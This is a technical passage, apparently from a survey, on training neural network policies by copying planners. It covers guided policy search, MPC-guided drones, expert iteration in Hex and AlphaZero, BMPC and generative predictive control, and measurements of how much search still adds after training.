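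A simulated peg-in-hole task is closer to the bridge example. The local controllers are given the hole's position, but the network receives only joint angles and velocities, which don't indicate that position at the start. A teacher optimized without regard to the student would push the peg straight into each hole, and the student would average the movements. Levine and colleagues trained on four hole positions and tested on four new ones. The resulting network slides the peg along the surface until it finds the slot. It searches physically, moving one peg along one path, so it doesn't need to compare candidate plans. Of two other policy search methods, one failed entirely and the other eventually managed only a single hole, in the two-dimensional version.

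### A step away and a projection back

Montgomery and Levine (2016), in *Guided Policy Search as Approximate Mirror Descent*, dropped the multipliers and put a hard limit δ on the divergence. Each iteration then has two steps:

q ← the distribution with the lowest average cost among those with KL(q‖p) ≤ δ,
p ← the policy, among those the network can represent, with the smallest KL(q‖p).

Mirror descent minimizes a function over a restricted set by taking a step of limited size, measured by a divergence such as KL, and then projecting the result back onto the set. Here the set contains every policy the network can represent. The teacher steps outside this set to lower the cost, and supervised learning projects the result back onto it. If the dynamics are linear, the cost is quadratic and the fitting problem is convex, the cost of the network's policy never rises from one iteration to the next.

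With a neural network the projection is only approximate, and Montgomery and Levine bound the damage. Let d be the largest KL divergence between teacher and student in any state at a given time step, let c be the highest possible cost of that step, and let Q be the highest possible total cost from there to the end. The student's cost exceeds the teacher's by at most

the sum, over time steps, of √(2d) · (c + 2Q).

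The bound is very loose. Suppose there are 200 steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the divergence is only 0.0001 nats at every step. For two normal distributions of equal spread, that is a difference in means of about 1.4 per cent of a standard deviation. The bound on the extra cost is then 571, although the total cost cannot exceed 200. Montgomery and Levine found that optimizing the bound directly made learning very slow. They use the bound to justify shrinking δ when the network lags behind its teacher. Their rule compares the improvement that the fitted model predicted for the teacher with the improvement that the network achieved. The rule leaves δ unchanged if the network achieved exactly half the predicted improvement, shrinks it if the network achieved less, and increases it if the network achieved more.

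Montgomery and Levine tested this on a blind peg task with four hole positions. After 12 iterations, the two variants that collected data with the local controllers succeeded in 83 and 92 per cent of attempts, compared with 75 per cent for the earlier method with multipliers. The two variants that collected data with the network both reached 58 per cent. With four holes and three training runs, each figure seems to come from 12 attempts, so one success changes it by about 8 points. They argue that no student could solve this task without an adapting teacher. The task's design supports this claim, but the results don't test it, because all five methods adapt the teacher.

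### Teachers that sample

The local controllers described so far come from linear-quadratic optimization, which approximates the dynamics near the current trajectory as linear and the cost as quadratic, then solves for the best controller under that approximation. This method can take large steps after few trials, but it needs the real dynamics and cost to be reasonably smooth nearby. *Path Integral Guided Policy Search* (Chebotar, Kalakrishnan and colleagues, 2016) gives door opening as a case where the method fails. If the gripper misses the handle, the door doesn't move, and the derivatives contain little information about how to do better.

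They use a sampling method instead, policy improvement with path integrals (PI²), which applies the same exponential weights as MPPI. The samples are attempts on a real door rather than rollouts in a model, so strictly speaking this teacher isn't a planner, although it scores and averages candidates in the same way. One iteration of the full method goes as follows:

1. Put the door in five random positions and run the current network ten times in each, with added noise.
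2. For each run i and time step t, add up the cost from t to the end of the run. Call this Sᵢ.
3. Weight the ten runs at each door position as MPPI does, in proportion to exp(−Sᵢ/λ).
4. Set the new command for step t to the weighted average of the commands in the ten runs, and the new covariance to their weighted covariance.
5. Train the network by supervised learning on the improved commands from all five positions, and use the average of the new covariances as its noise in the next iteration.

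The engineer doesn't set the temperature λ directly. It follows from a limit δ on the KL divergence between the improved distribution and the network. At each time step, the algorithm picks the λ that minimizes

λδ + λ log( average of exp(−Sᵢ/λ) ),

and at this λ the weights are δ nats away from equal weights. For the three candidates with costs 1, 2 and 4 from the first section, a limit of 0.38 nats gives λ ≈ 1 and weights of about 70, 26 and 4 per cent. A tighter limit of 0.10 nats gives λ ≈ 2.5 and weights of 51, 34 and 15. The limit therefore controls how far the teacher may run ahead of the student in a single iteration. The spread adjusts itself as well, whereas Williams and colleagues keep it fixed in their racing controller.

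Constraining the teacher to stay close to the network allows each iteration to use new door positions. PI² can do this because it compares its result with the network, which can act at any position, whereas a method that compares each local controller with its own predecessor has to return to the same positions every time. Chebotar and colleagues tested this by training two policies, each with 350 runs and starting from five human demonstrations. The policy that trained on the same five door positions throughout opened the door in 43.3 per cent of 30 random test positions. The policy that switched to new random positions after two iterations opened it in 93.3 per cent. On a task of picking up a bottle and setting it upright, the success rate rose from 40 to 86.7 per cent after 20 further iterations, but that comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from varying the positions rather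 than from the extra training.

Chebotar and colleagues compared the two kinds of teacher on a single door, moved 5 centimetres from its position in the demonstration. With ten attempts per iteration, PI² opened the door in half of the attempts after two updates and consistently after three. The linear-quadratic teacher could not deal with the contact. However, PI² needed demonstrations close enough, and noise large enough, for the robot to touch the handle in at least 10 per cent of attempts. Otherwise, all the samples would score about equally badly.

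In a simulated task with a moving point, they also trained a network directly on the weighted samples, without first combining them into a local controller. Training tended to become unstable, but not when the policy was linear. They suggest that a nonlinear network trains more reliably on consistent targets, such as the commands of one optimized controller, than on noisy individual samples.

### MPC as the guide

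Local controllers have to run on the robot while they are still poor, which is a problem if a crash would break the robot. In *Learning Deep Control Policies for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles with MPC-Guided Policy Search*, Zhang, Kahn and colleagues (2015) use MPC to fly the drone instead. The MPC cost includes a term that penalizes disagreement with the network, and the network never flies during training. The MPC uses derivatives rather than samples and has access to the drone's full state, while the network receives 30 laser distance readings along with velocity and orientation.

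In simulation, the student trained on flights past a single cylinder and was tested in a forest of cylinders. In some experiments, the planner's model was wrong. When two rotors were off by 8 per cent, the version without MPC crashed 46 times in 360 training flights, and the full method never crashed. The full method's student then flew for 96 seconds on average before crashing, compared with 60 for the student trained without MPC. With a correct model, the full method's student did not fly longer (53 seconds against 57). In a winding hallway with the same rotor error, MPC with a simpler cost function produced a better student than the full method. The evidence for safer training is therefore stronger than the evidence for better students.

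In *PLATO* (Kahn, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), the MPC teacher solves its problem twice at each step. The drone executes the first solution, which includes the penalty λ · KL(q‖p), and the student trains on the second, which omits it. The student therefore sees states similar to those it would reach itself, as in DAgger, without flying the drone during training. With λ near zero this is plain imitation, and as λ grows it approaches a form of DAgger in which the student does all the flying after the first round. In simulated canyons and forests, the drone crashed less than once per training iteration on average under PLATO. When the environment changed from canyon to forest partway through training, the DAgger variants crashed many times.

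PLATO keeps the penalty but not the original purpose of guided policy search, because its training targets come from an unconstrained teacher. On the bridge, its student would still learn to cross half the time. Its cost bound, like DAgger's, assumes that the student can fit the teacher's answers closely. That assumption seems to have held well enough in these flights, where the laser or camera shows the obstacles that matter. PLATO's students flew considerably longer than those trained with Zhang and colleagues' method in a forest task built to suit that method, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

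### What remains in current systems

The 2025 and 2026 systems in the previous section keep the division between a teacher with full information and a student with sensors, but they drop the multipliers and the separate local controller for each starting position. Those were worth using when every trial ran on a real robot and only a few hundred trials were practical. A simulator can run many thousands of rollouts in parallel, so trials are plentiful, and a sampling planner in it needs no linear model.

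The KL term remains, but it often serves a different purpose. When a network supplies the prior for a planner such as MPPI, the term keeps the planner near the network's proposals, mainly to make the search more effective.

Engineers now often design the teacher to be easier to copy instead of adding a penalty, as with Samuel and Verma's fixed rule for the arm's posture or the one-second horizon of Loquercio and colleagues. Both designs require someone to notice in advance what the student will lack. A KL penalty does not require this, but it can hold back a teacher whose student is merely undertrained. Another remedy is reinforcement learning after the copying stage, as in the outdoor drone of Dutta and colleagues. The student then trains on the cost itself and can learn that the detour is better, but this takes many more trials.

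## Expert iteration: using the trained network to improve the planner

A student that copies a fixed planner is unlikely to become much better than that planner. Expert iteration removes this limit by putting the trained network inside the planner. The planner makes better choices because it starts its search from the network's suggestions, called the prior, and the network then trains on those choices. Path integral guided policy search comes close to this, since the robot's attempts in each iteration are noisy runs of the current network. In expert iteration, however, the improvement comes from planning with a model, and the network usually also supplies a value estimate, which predicts the final result or the remaining cost from a given state.

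1. Collect states by letting the current network act, or the planner with the network inside it.
2. Run the planner in each state. It favours candidates according to the network's distribution p, and where its look-ahead stops, it scores the state it has reached with the network's value estimate.
3. Store the planner's resulting distribution π over actions.
4. Fit the network's distribution to π, and its value estimate to the results of the games or runs.
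5. Put the new network inside the planner and return to step 1.

### Learning Hex from a tree search

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) named the method expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* and tested it on Hex with a 9 by 9 board. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect their own two opposite edges of the board.

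Their first teacher was plain MCTS with 10,000 simulations per move, which evaluated positions by playing random moves to the end of the game. Using 100,000 positions, they trained one network to predict the move MCTS chose and another to predict the share of visits each move received. The two networks mispredicted the teacher's move about equally often (47.0 and 47.7 per cent of the time), but the one trained on visit shares was stronger by 50 ± 13 Elo points. A 50-point lead corresponds to winning about 57 per cent of games. If two moves receive 5,100 and 4,900 visits, they are probably about equally good, and training on visit shares penalizes the network very little for preferring the second. Training on the chosen move alone treats that preference as a full error, so the network uses capacity on distinctions that hardly matter.

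Expert iteration is another reason to copy the whole distribution, because the next planner uses the network's probabilities for every move, including those the current planner rejected. *Long-Horizon Multi-Object Rearrangement via Distilled Tree Search over Continuous Actions* (2026) measures the effect in a robot planning task. When the network trained only on the steps of successful plans, the next search succeeded in 32.3 per cent of cases. Training on every feasible step in the search tree raised this to 52.8 per cent, because the tree also contained useful plans the search had not completed.

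The Hex network gained another 120 Elo points over three more rounds of DAgger. Playing without search, it was about even with its MCTS teacher, winning 87 of 162 games.

Anthony and colleagues then put the network inside the search. In each position, MCTS added a bonus to every move a, equal to

100 · p(a) / (n(a) + 1),

where n(a) is the number of times the search has already tried the move. The bonus directs early simulations towards the network's preferred moves and fades as evidence from the search accumulates. The combined planner won 97 per cent of games against plain MCTS. Evaluating the network halved the speed of the search, but this was a small price, since doubling the number of simulations in plain MCTS gave a win rate of only 56 per cent against the original.

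*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* compares the full loop with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that adjusts the network directly from game results, without planning. Both started from the same network, which had been trained to copy the planner. Expert iteration produced stronger networks for the same number of network evaluations, and its five training runs varied little. Adding a value estimate improved the planner further. Later networks, using a single evaluation per move and no search, comfortably beat planners from earlier in training that ran thousands of simulations per move.

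The final planner, with 10,000 simulations per move, won 75.3 per cent of games against MoHex 1.0, a former computer Hex champion, when MoHex ran the same number. It won 59.3 per cent when MoHex ran ten times as many. Anthony and colleagues could not obtain a newer version of MoHex, which was about 250 Elo points stronger than MoHex 1.0 on a larger board.

### AlphaZero's training loop

DeepMind developed the same loop independently for Go and then generalized it. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, started from a network with random weights and gave it only the rules of each game. The network takes a position and returns move probabilities p and a value v, its prediction of the result, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. MCTS with 800 simulations per move chooses the moves for both players,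 and the network then trains on these games with the loss

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + a small penalty on large weights,

where z is the actual result and π(a) is the share of visits that the search gave to move a. The middle term equals KL(π‖p) plus a quantity that doesn't depend on the weights, so this is the KL loss for copying a planner, combined with a squared error for the value.

AlphaZero scores each new position with v, without the random playouts that the Hex planner uses, and averages these values over the branch. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging lets the network's errors partly cancel. Alpha-beta search, the traditional method in chess programs, instead assumes best play by both sides, which can carry the largest error up to the root of the tree.

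Silver and colleagues trained AlphaZero on chess for nine hours, using 44 million games. They used 5,000 processors to generate the games and 64 newer ones to train the network, so nearly all the processors were used for planning. AlphaZero then played 100 games at one minute per move against Stockfish, a leading chess program, winning 28 and drawing 72. It examined about 80,000 positions per second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. The result depends on both the network and the search, since AlphaZero also planned during the match.

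### Why visit counts resemble a penalized optimum

The rule that directs AlphaZero's search looks unrelated to the exponential weighting in MPPI. In each position, the search tries the move with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · p(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)),

where Q(a) is the average result found so far after move a, N is the total number of simulations that have passed through the position, and c is a constant. Its designers chose this formula by hand. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that it approximately solves a problem much like the one from which the exponential weights follow.

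Let A be the number of legal moves, and let y(a) = (1 + n(a)) / (A + N) be the share of visits that move a has received, counting one extra visit for each move. The selection formula then becomes

Q(a) + λ · p(a) / y(a), with λ = c√N / (A + N).

Now consider the objective

(average of Q under y) − λ · KL(p‖y).

If we increase y(a) slightly, the objective changes at exactly the rate Q(a) + λ · p(a)/y(a). Each simulation therefore goes to the move whose share is most worth increasing. This raises the move's share and lowers its score, until the scores of all moves are about equal. At the optimum they all equal some constant α, which gives

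y(a) = λ · p(a) / (α − Q(a)),

with α chosen so that the shares add up to one.

This resembles the exponentially weighted prior, but with the two distributions in the KL divergence swapped. The difference matters most at low temperatures. Suppose two moves have values 1 and 0 and equal prior probabilities. At λ = 1, the better move gets a probability of 0.71 under AlphaZero's form and 0.73 under the exponential form. At λ = 0.1, the worse move keeps 4.8 per cent under AlphaZero's form but only 0.005 per cent under the exponential form, so AlphaZero's targets rule out moves more slowly.

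In AlphaZero, λ depends on the number of simulations. With 30 legal moves and c = 1, it falls from 0.088 after 50 simulations to 0.034 after 800, so a longer search gives more weight to its own results and less to the network.

The approximation is poor when there are few simulations. If the optimum stayed fixed during the search, no move's visit share would differ from it by more than (A − 1)/(A + N). This bound is 0.035 for 30 moves and 800 simulations, but 0.74 for 18 moves and 5 simulations, where the visit shares mean very little. Grill and colleagues therefore calculated the optimum exactly and used it in place of the visit counts. On the video game *Ms Pacman*, with 5 simulations per move, this greatly improved a scaled-down version of MuZero, a relative of AlphaZero that searches in a learned model. Most of the improvement came from giving the network a better training target. With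 50 simulations, the two versions performed about equally well.

### What repetition does to the prior

The effect of the loop is easiest to calculate with the exponential form. Suppose that every plan V has a fixed cost S(V), that the planner reaches its optimum exactly, and that the network copies the result exactly. One round turns the current distribution p into p · exp(−S/λ), normalized. The next round multiplies by the same factor again. If training starts from p₀, then after K rounds

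p_K(V) = p₀(V) · exp(−K · S(V)/λ) / Z,

where Z again makes the probabilities add up to one. This is what a single round would give with the temperature divided by K. Repetition therefore has the same effect as planning once from the original prior at a much lower temperature.

If two plans have costs 0 and 1, the temperature is 1 and the starting odds are even, each round multiplies the odds in favour of the better plan by e, or about 2.72. The last column of the table uses AlphaZero's form of the penalty instead, with λ also held at 1. In this example, each round then replaces the better plan's probability with its square root.

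| Rounds | Better plan, exponential form | Bits of KL from the start | Better plan, AlphaZero's form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

With two equally likely plans, the number of bits cannot exceed 1. If training runs for five rounds and the planner then searches once more at run time, with the network as its prior, that search adds a sixth round to the five already stored in the weights, and the chosen action comes from the sixth row. In this example the first five rounds add 0.94 bits and the sixth adds about 0.03.

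Repetition also weakens the influence of the original prior. In Lee's example of a single command, one round gives a mean of 2/3 instead of 1, while five rounds give a mean of 10/11 and a variance of 1/11.

Training a network between rounds helps because a planner has a limited number of samples, even though one round at a low temperature gives the same distribution in theory. Suppose the cost is (v − 6)², the temperature is 20, and the prior is standard normal. Fifty rounds give a normal distribution with mean 5 and variance 1/6. One round at a temperature of 0.4 has the same exact solution, but a planner that draws 1,200 candidates from the original prior has less than a 4 per cent chance of finding even one above 4. With repeated rounds, the first round has to shift the mean by only about half a standard deviation, which 1,200 samples can do easily, and the second round samples from the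 shifted distribution.

### Where the calculation fails

Real training loops violate each of the three assumptions. If the network copies the planner imperfectly, each round also multiplies a plan's probability by an error factor. Random errors partly cancel over many rounds, but consistent errors accumulate just as the cost term does. Suppose two plans differ in cost by only 0.1. At λ = 1, an exact round multiplies the better plan's odds by 1.105. If the network always overstates the worse plan's odds by a factor of 1.2, perhaps because that plan is easier to represent, the better plan's odds shrink by 8 per cent per round. After twenty rounds from an even start, the better plan has a probability of 0.16, even though the planner's update raised its odds in every round.

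AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor of AlphaZero, guarded against such decline by replacing the planner's network only when a new one won more than 55 per cent of the games in an evaluation match against it. AlphaZero dropped this test and updates a single network continually. Anthony and colleagues also omitted the test, because it would have required too much computation, and still saw steady improvement.

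An error that brings a good plan's probability close to zero is especially hard to undo, because every later round multiplies that small probability. AlphaZero therefore adds random noise to the prior at the root of each search, so that the search sometimes tries moves to which the network gives very low probability. The Hex planner always tries every move at the root at least once.

The cost of a plan also changes during training if the planner looks only a few steps ahead, because it relies on the network's value estimate for the rest, and that estimate changes from round to round. The exponent then contains the sum S₁ + S₂ + … + S_K instead of K times a fixed cost. If the value estimate ranks two plans the wrong way round in the first two rounds, it takes two correct rounds of equal strength to restore the starting odds. But errors that vary from round to round average out in the sum.

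Finally, the calculation describes a single state, but one network has to handle many. As the network improves, it reaches new states, and training on them can worsen its outputs in the old ones. Keeping old data helps to prevent this. The version of expert iteration that adds each round's data to all the earlier data would be exactly DAgger if the planner did not improve. In Hex, training on all past data worked slightly better than training on the most recent 243,000 moves. But the training targets in old data come from a weaker planner, and replanning every stored state with the current network can take more compute than the rest of training.

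### Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control

Wang and colleagues apply expert iteration to simulated robots with continuous actions, and much of their method deals with the computation that replanning requires. They build on TD-MPC2, which learns a model of the environment from experience and plans in it with MPPI. TD-MPC2 also has a policy network that suggests candidates, but trains it to maximize a learned value estimate, not to copy the planner. On difficult tasks, such as making a simulated dog run, the planner did well but the network did much worse. The weak network also made the planner worse, because the planner plans only three steps ahead and then relies on an estimate of how well the network would do from there.

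In Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control (BMPC), the network copies the planner:

1. At each step, MPPI draws some candidate sequences from the network and the rest from a Gaussian. It scores them with the learned model plus the value estimate at the end, and refits the Gaussian to a weighted average of the best. It repeats this several times.
2. The robot carries out an action sampled from the final Gaussian, and the system stores that Gaussian's mean and spread with the state.
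3. The network, whose output is also a Gaussian, trains on the KL divergence from the stored distribution. A small bonus for randomness keeps its spread from shrinking too fast.
4. The value estimate trains on predictions from the learned model of what happens when the network acts.

The size of this divergence varies greatly between tasks. Wang and colleagues therefore divided it by a running measure of its range, which let them use the same settings for all 42 tasks.

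Earlier expert iteration methods built for small amounts of data replanned at least 99 per cent of their training samples at every update and then discarded the results. BMPC replans 20 samples at every tenth update and writes the results back into the stored data. With 256 samples per update, it replans 20 of every 2,560, or 0.8 per cent. This adds 10 to 20 per cent to the training time. Replanning less often made performance worse, and replanning more often helped little.

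The tests covered 28 tasks from a standard set of simulated bodies and 14 with a humanoid robot that has up to 61 action dimensions. BMPC matched or beat TD-MPC2 on most of them, with the largest gains on the dog and humanoid tasks. On the seven hardest of the 28, BMPC needed an average of 90,000 steps of experience to score 795 out of 1,000, while TD-MPC2 needed 360,000. On the easier task of making a two-legged figure walk, both needed about the same time. BMPC's network alone performed almost as well as its planner.

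Wang and colleagues then tested which use of the better network mattered on the dog and humanoid running tasks. Using the copied network only to propose candidates for MPPI did not improve performance. Performance improved once they also trained the value estimate on the copied network's behaviour. In terms of the repeated weighting, the gain on these tasks came from a more accurate cost S rather than a better prior. This is plausible because the planner looks only three steps ahead, so most of the score comes from the value estimate.

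### Generative Predictive Control

Kurtz and Burdick use no value estimate, and their student is a flow-matching network, a close relative of the diffusion model. To train it, they take a plan U from the planner, a noise sequence U₀ and a random number t between 0 and 1. Given the state, t and the point tU + (1 − t)U₀ between noise and plan, the network learns to output the direction U − U₀. At run time, it starts from noise and follows its output directions in small steps to a plan.

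Training such a network once on a sampling planner's output works poorly, because the plans are noisy. Kurtz and Burdick explain why with a result about the update that MPPI and similar planners make. If the candidates are Gaussian with spread σ around the old plan, then

new plan − old plan ≈ σ² · ∇ log p_σ(old plan),

where p_σ is the distribution that favours low-cost plans, blurred by Gaussian noise of spread σ. The symbol ∇ denotes the gradient, the direction in which the logarithm rises fastest. One planning step therefore moves the plan uphill towards better ones, but the result is usually still some way from the best. A network trained on these results learns to reproduce half-finished plans, along with the random error from using a limited number of samples.

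Kurtz and Burdick address this by alternating between planning and training. At every control step, in many simulations at once, the planner draws some candidates from a Gaussian around its previous plan and the rest from the partly trained network. It updates the plan, executes the first action in simulation and stores the plan with the state. The network then trains on the stored pairs, and the next round starts with better candidates. Kurtz and Burdick keep the Gaussian candidates throughout to prevent the distribution from collapsing, since a planner that sampled only from the network could never find plans the network doesn't already produce. They mostly use a planner that keeps only the best-scoring candidate, which increases this risk.

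Kurtz and Burdick tested the method in simulation on seven systems, from a pendulum to a humanoid with 29 degrees of freedom that has to stand up. The average cost of the network's plans fell from round to round, apart from noise from random starting states. Used alone, the network matched or outperformed the sampling planner on every system except the humanoid, which it could not reliably make stand. Adding the network's plans to the planner's candidates worked on the humanoid. Kurtz and Burdick expect that a value estimate would help most with the network's failure, because it would allow a shorter horizon and so a smaller space of plans to sample from. The BMPC experiments support the general idea, although they use a different type of student.

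Because the network learns from the planner, engineers can change its behaviour by changing how the planner scores candidates. Kurtz and Burdick ran each candidate on eight versions of a simulated crane with slightly different properties, such as the mass of the load, and scored it by either its average cost or a measure that emphasizes the worst cases. When the test crane differed from the model, the network trained on the worst-case measure visited 50 targets in 139 seconds, compared with 184 for the network trained on the average and 165 for one trained without variation. When the model was accurate, the worst-case network was the slowest, at 133 seconds against 103 and 106 for the others. These results come from a single sequence of targets, so the differences are only suggestive.

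### Language models and amplification

Researchers also use tree search to train language models. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey, distinguishes this from searching at run time, which improves an answer without changing the model. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) trains a model in a loop like AlphaZero's. The model first trains on explanations of chess positions written by a stronger language model. At this stage it writes fluently but often recommends weak or illegal moves. It then proposes promising moves and an evaluation for each position, an alpha-beta search uses these to find better play, and the model trains on the improved explanations. By contrast, *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues, 2026) transfers results only from the search to the language model. It trains separate game-playing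 networks on four board games, turns records of the networks' searches into written reasoning, and trains a language model on the text. The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.1 to 36.6. But a control that learned from a simple rule-based player, without any search, reached 33.9, so most of the gain doesn't depend on the search. Llama-3.1-8B, another open model, did not improve in mathematics with this method.

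Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed iterated amplification and distillation, a version of the loop for tasks that have no rules or score to search against. In the amplification step, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones, giving these to copies of the current model, and combining the replies. In the distillation step, a new model is trained to give the combined answer directly, and the person then works with copies of the new model on harder questions. The person and the copies together act as the planner, and the model acts as the policy. Christiano hoped the model could become more capable than the person this way while still reflecting that person's judgement. The loop has nothing like the fixed cost S or the result of a finished game to expose a mistake shared by the person and the model. A consistent error in how the person splits questions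 or the model copies answers could therefore grow from round to round, like the copying error in the example of the two plans.

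## How much a planner still adds after training

Expert iteration produces two controllers, the trained network alone and a planner that uses the network. The difference in their performance is what planning still adds at run time. When the network is trained to imitate the planner, researchers also call this difference the amortization gap.

### Removing the search from MuZero

MuZero, a relative of AlphaZero that searches in a learned model, uses tree search in three ways. During training, the search produces the distribution over actions that the network copies, and it chooses the agent's actions, which determine the states in the training data. After training, it chooses the actions again. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) trained versions of MuZero that use search in only some of these ways. Without search,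 the training targets come from a single step of look-ahead in the learned model, and the agent samples its actions from the network's distribution.

| Version | Training targets | Actions in training | Actions after training | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | One step of look-ahead | Network | Network | 46.7% |
| Search for targets only | Search | Network | Network | 68.5% |
| Search for data only | One step of look-ahead | Search | Network | 66.7% |
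| Search for both | Search | Search | Network | 90.3% |
| Full MuZero | Search | Search | Search | 100% |

The scale runs from 0 for a network with random weights to 100 for full MuZero. Each median covers 80 runs, ten on each of eight tasks. Three of the tasks involve controlling simulated bodies (Acrobot, Cheetah and Humanoid), and the others are the Atari games *Ms. Pacman* and *Hero*, a small maze game called Minipacman, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and Go on a 9 by 9 board. The searches used only 10 to 150 simulations per decision.

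The last two versions train in the same way, so the 9.7-point difference between them comes from searching at run time. Search during training adds much more, 43.6 points over the one-step version. Its two uses complement each other, since each adds only about 20 points alone. Cheetah, Sokoban and Go gained more from better targets, and the other five tasks gained more from better data.

Run-time search made little difference in most tasks, but it was crucial in Acrobot and Go. In Acrobot, a two-link pendulum has to swing itself upright, and the version tested rewards the agent only when it succeeds. In Go, MuZero with search won 72 per cent of its games against Pachi, a strong amateur-level program, while the network alone did much worse.

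These networks still performed reasonably well, even in Sokoban and Go, when the search used to train them was limited to two steps of look-ahead.

### When more search makes the agent worse

Hamrick and colleagues also took trained agents and changed only the number of simulations at run time, on every task except Go. Searching with the same budget as in training improved the score by 7.4 points over no search. Raising the budget to 625 simulations then lowered the score by a median of 4.7 points. Scores rose slightly on Acrobot and Sokoban and fell on Minipacman.

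The learned model is one likely reason, because its errors compound as the search looks further ahead. However, replacing it with the real simulator helped only a little, with larger budgets adding a median of about 2 points over the original agents. The score on *Ms. Pacman* more than doubled, but the simulator also gave the search hidden information, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

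The value estimate is a second source of error. To test it, Hamrick and colleagues replaced MCTS with breadth-first search, which tries every action regardless of the network's preferences. Performance dropped sharply, even with the perfect simulator. Sokoban has five possible actions, so five simulations are enough to try each action once and choose the one with the highest estimated value. This did far worse than following the network without search, probably because the agent rarely takes bad actions during training, which leaves its value estimate unreliable in the states they lead to. A search that tries every action will then sometimes choose one because its estimate is too high.

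He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured the same weakness in the learned model. They trained 80 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), Lunar Lander and the Atari game *Breakout*. For each sampled state, they compared the model's predicted reward with the true reward for every possible sequence of four or eight actions. The errors were largest for the sequences that the agent was least likely to choose. When they removed the network's prior (its preferences among actions) from the search, so that the search explored all actions equally, planning in the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and *Breakout*. The prior therefore also keeps the search where the model is accurate.

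He et al. found a larger benefit from planning than Hamrick et al. did. In all three tasks, the agent scored substantially higher with MCTS than with the network alone throughout training. Part of the gain came from the value estimate. When they replaced it with random rollouts in the learned model, planning still improved on the network in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by less than planning with the true model, and it did not help in Breakout. He et al. suggest that Hamrick et al.'s networks may already have been close to optimal on many tasks, which would leave the planner little to add.

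Hamrick and colleagues tested whether planning helps in unfamiliar situations by training Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and then giving them mazes of a different kind. Search with the learned model improved scores very slightly up to 125 simulations, but scores dropped sharply beyond that. Search with the true simulator helped more, especially for agents trained on few mazes, but scores levelled off far below those of an agent trained directly on the new mazes. Even with a perfect model, the search still depends on a value estimate and prior learned from the old mazes.

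### The gap in TD-MPC2

In continuous control, the clearest measurements of the gap between planner and policy are for TD-MPC2, whose policy network is not trained to copy its MPPI planner. Wang and colleagues compared the two on three running tasks. On Walker Run, where a two-legged figure runs in two dimensions, the network performed about as well as the planner. On Humanoid Run and Dog Run, the network struggled to improve while the planner kept performing well.

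They also measured how much the planner improves on the network at each step, according to the learned model. The model scores a plan by adding up the predicted rewards R over the planning horizon H and the estimated value Q of what follows:

Q̂(z, plan) = R₀ + γR₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹R_{H−1} + γᴴ · Q(z_H, a_H).

Here z is the model's internal representation of the current state, z_H and a_H are the predicted state and the action at the end of the horizon, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. If the network proposes n plans, the planner's improvement is

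ΔQ̂(z) = Q̂(z, the plan MPPI selects) − (1/n) Σ Q̂(z, the i-th plan from the network).

A ΔQ̂ near zero means that the planner finds little better than the network's average proposal. On Walker Run, ΔQ̂ was small, so the planner had little room to improve on the network. On Humanoid Run and Dog Run, ΔQ̂ kept rising during training, so the network fell further behind its planner.

ΔQ̂ can be too high because it is calculated from the same learned-model scores that the planner uses to select plans. If 1,000 plans are equally good and the model's score for each has a random error with a standard deviation of one point, the highest-scoring plan will appear about 3.2 points better than the average. The rewards the two controllers actually earned are therefore stronger evidence, and they showed the same pattern on these tasks.

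BMPC trains its network to copy the planner, and the gap between the two was barely noticeable, even on the dog and humanoid tasks. The earlier gap in TD-MPC2 came from how it trained its policy rather than from a lack of capacity, since BMPC had fewer weights (3 million against 5 million). With BMPC's training method, an engineer can remove the planner after training and lose almost no performance on these tasks.

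A small gap between the network and the planner doesn't prove that the network is good, since a network can match a weak planner. In this case the planner had also improved, so the network had a stronger planner to match.

### Go and chess without search

AlphaGo Zero also trained its network to copy the planner, but search still added 2,130 Elo points after training. In 2017, DeepMind rated the full system at 5,185 and the network alone, playing its most probable move without search, at 3,055. Under the Elo formula, a player who is d points weaker expects a share 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)) of the points, which for this gap is about one win in 200,000 games. That share is too small to measure directly, so the figure depends on a chain of intermediate opponents. The network alone was still a strong player, rated only 89 points below the version of AlphaGo that used search to beat the European champion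 Fan Hui in 2015.

For chess, the size of the gap is harder to establish because the ratings come from different pools of players. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Both use search. It also lists 2,895 for a network with 270 million weights that Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind built in 2024 to play without tree search. That rating comes from fast games on the website Lichess, mostly against humans, while the engines' ratings come from games between programs. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) reports that the same network was rated only 2,299 in a tournament of engines. The network is therefore 757 or 1,353 points below Stockfish, depending on which rating is used, but neither difference is a sound measurement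 of what search adds.

Miłosz and colleagues also avoid calling such networks grandmasters. Nobody has tested them in long games, and online ratings tend to be well above over-the-board ratings for players of equal strength.

The word "searchless" covers several kinds of system. The network of Ruoss and colleagues evaluates each legal move separately and plays the one with the highest estimated value. In the terms used here, it is a planner with a horizon of one move. With 30 legal moves, this choice contributes at most 4.9 bits of optimization at run time. Other systems replace tree search with a short, fixed decoding procedure, such as keeping a few promising continuations.

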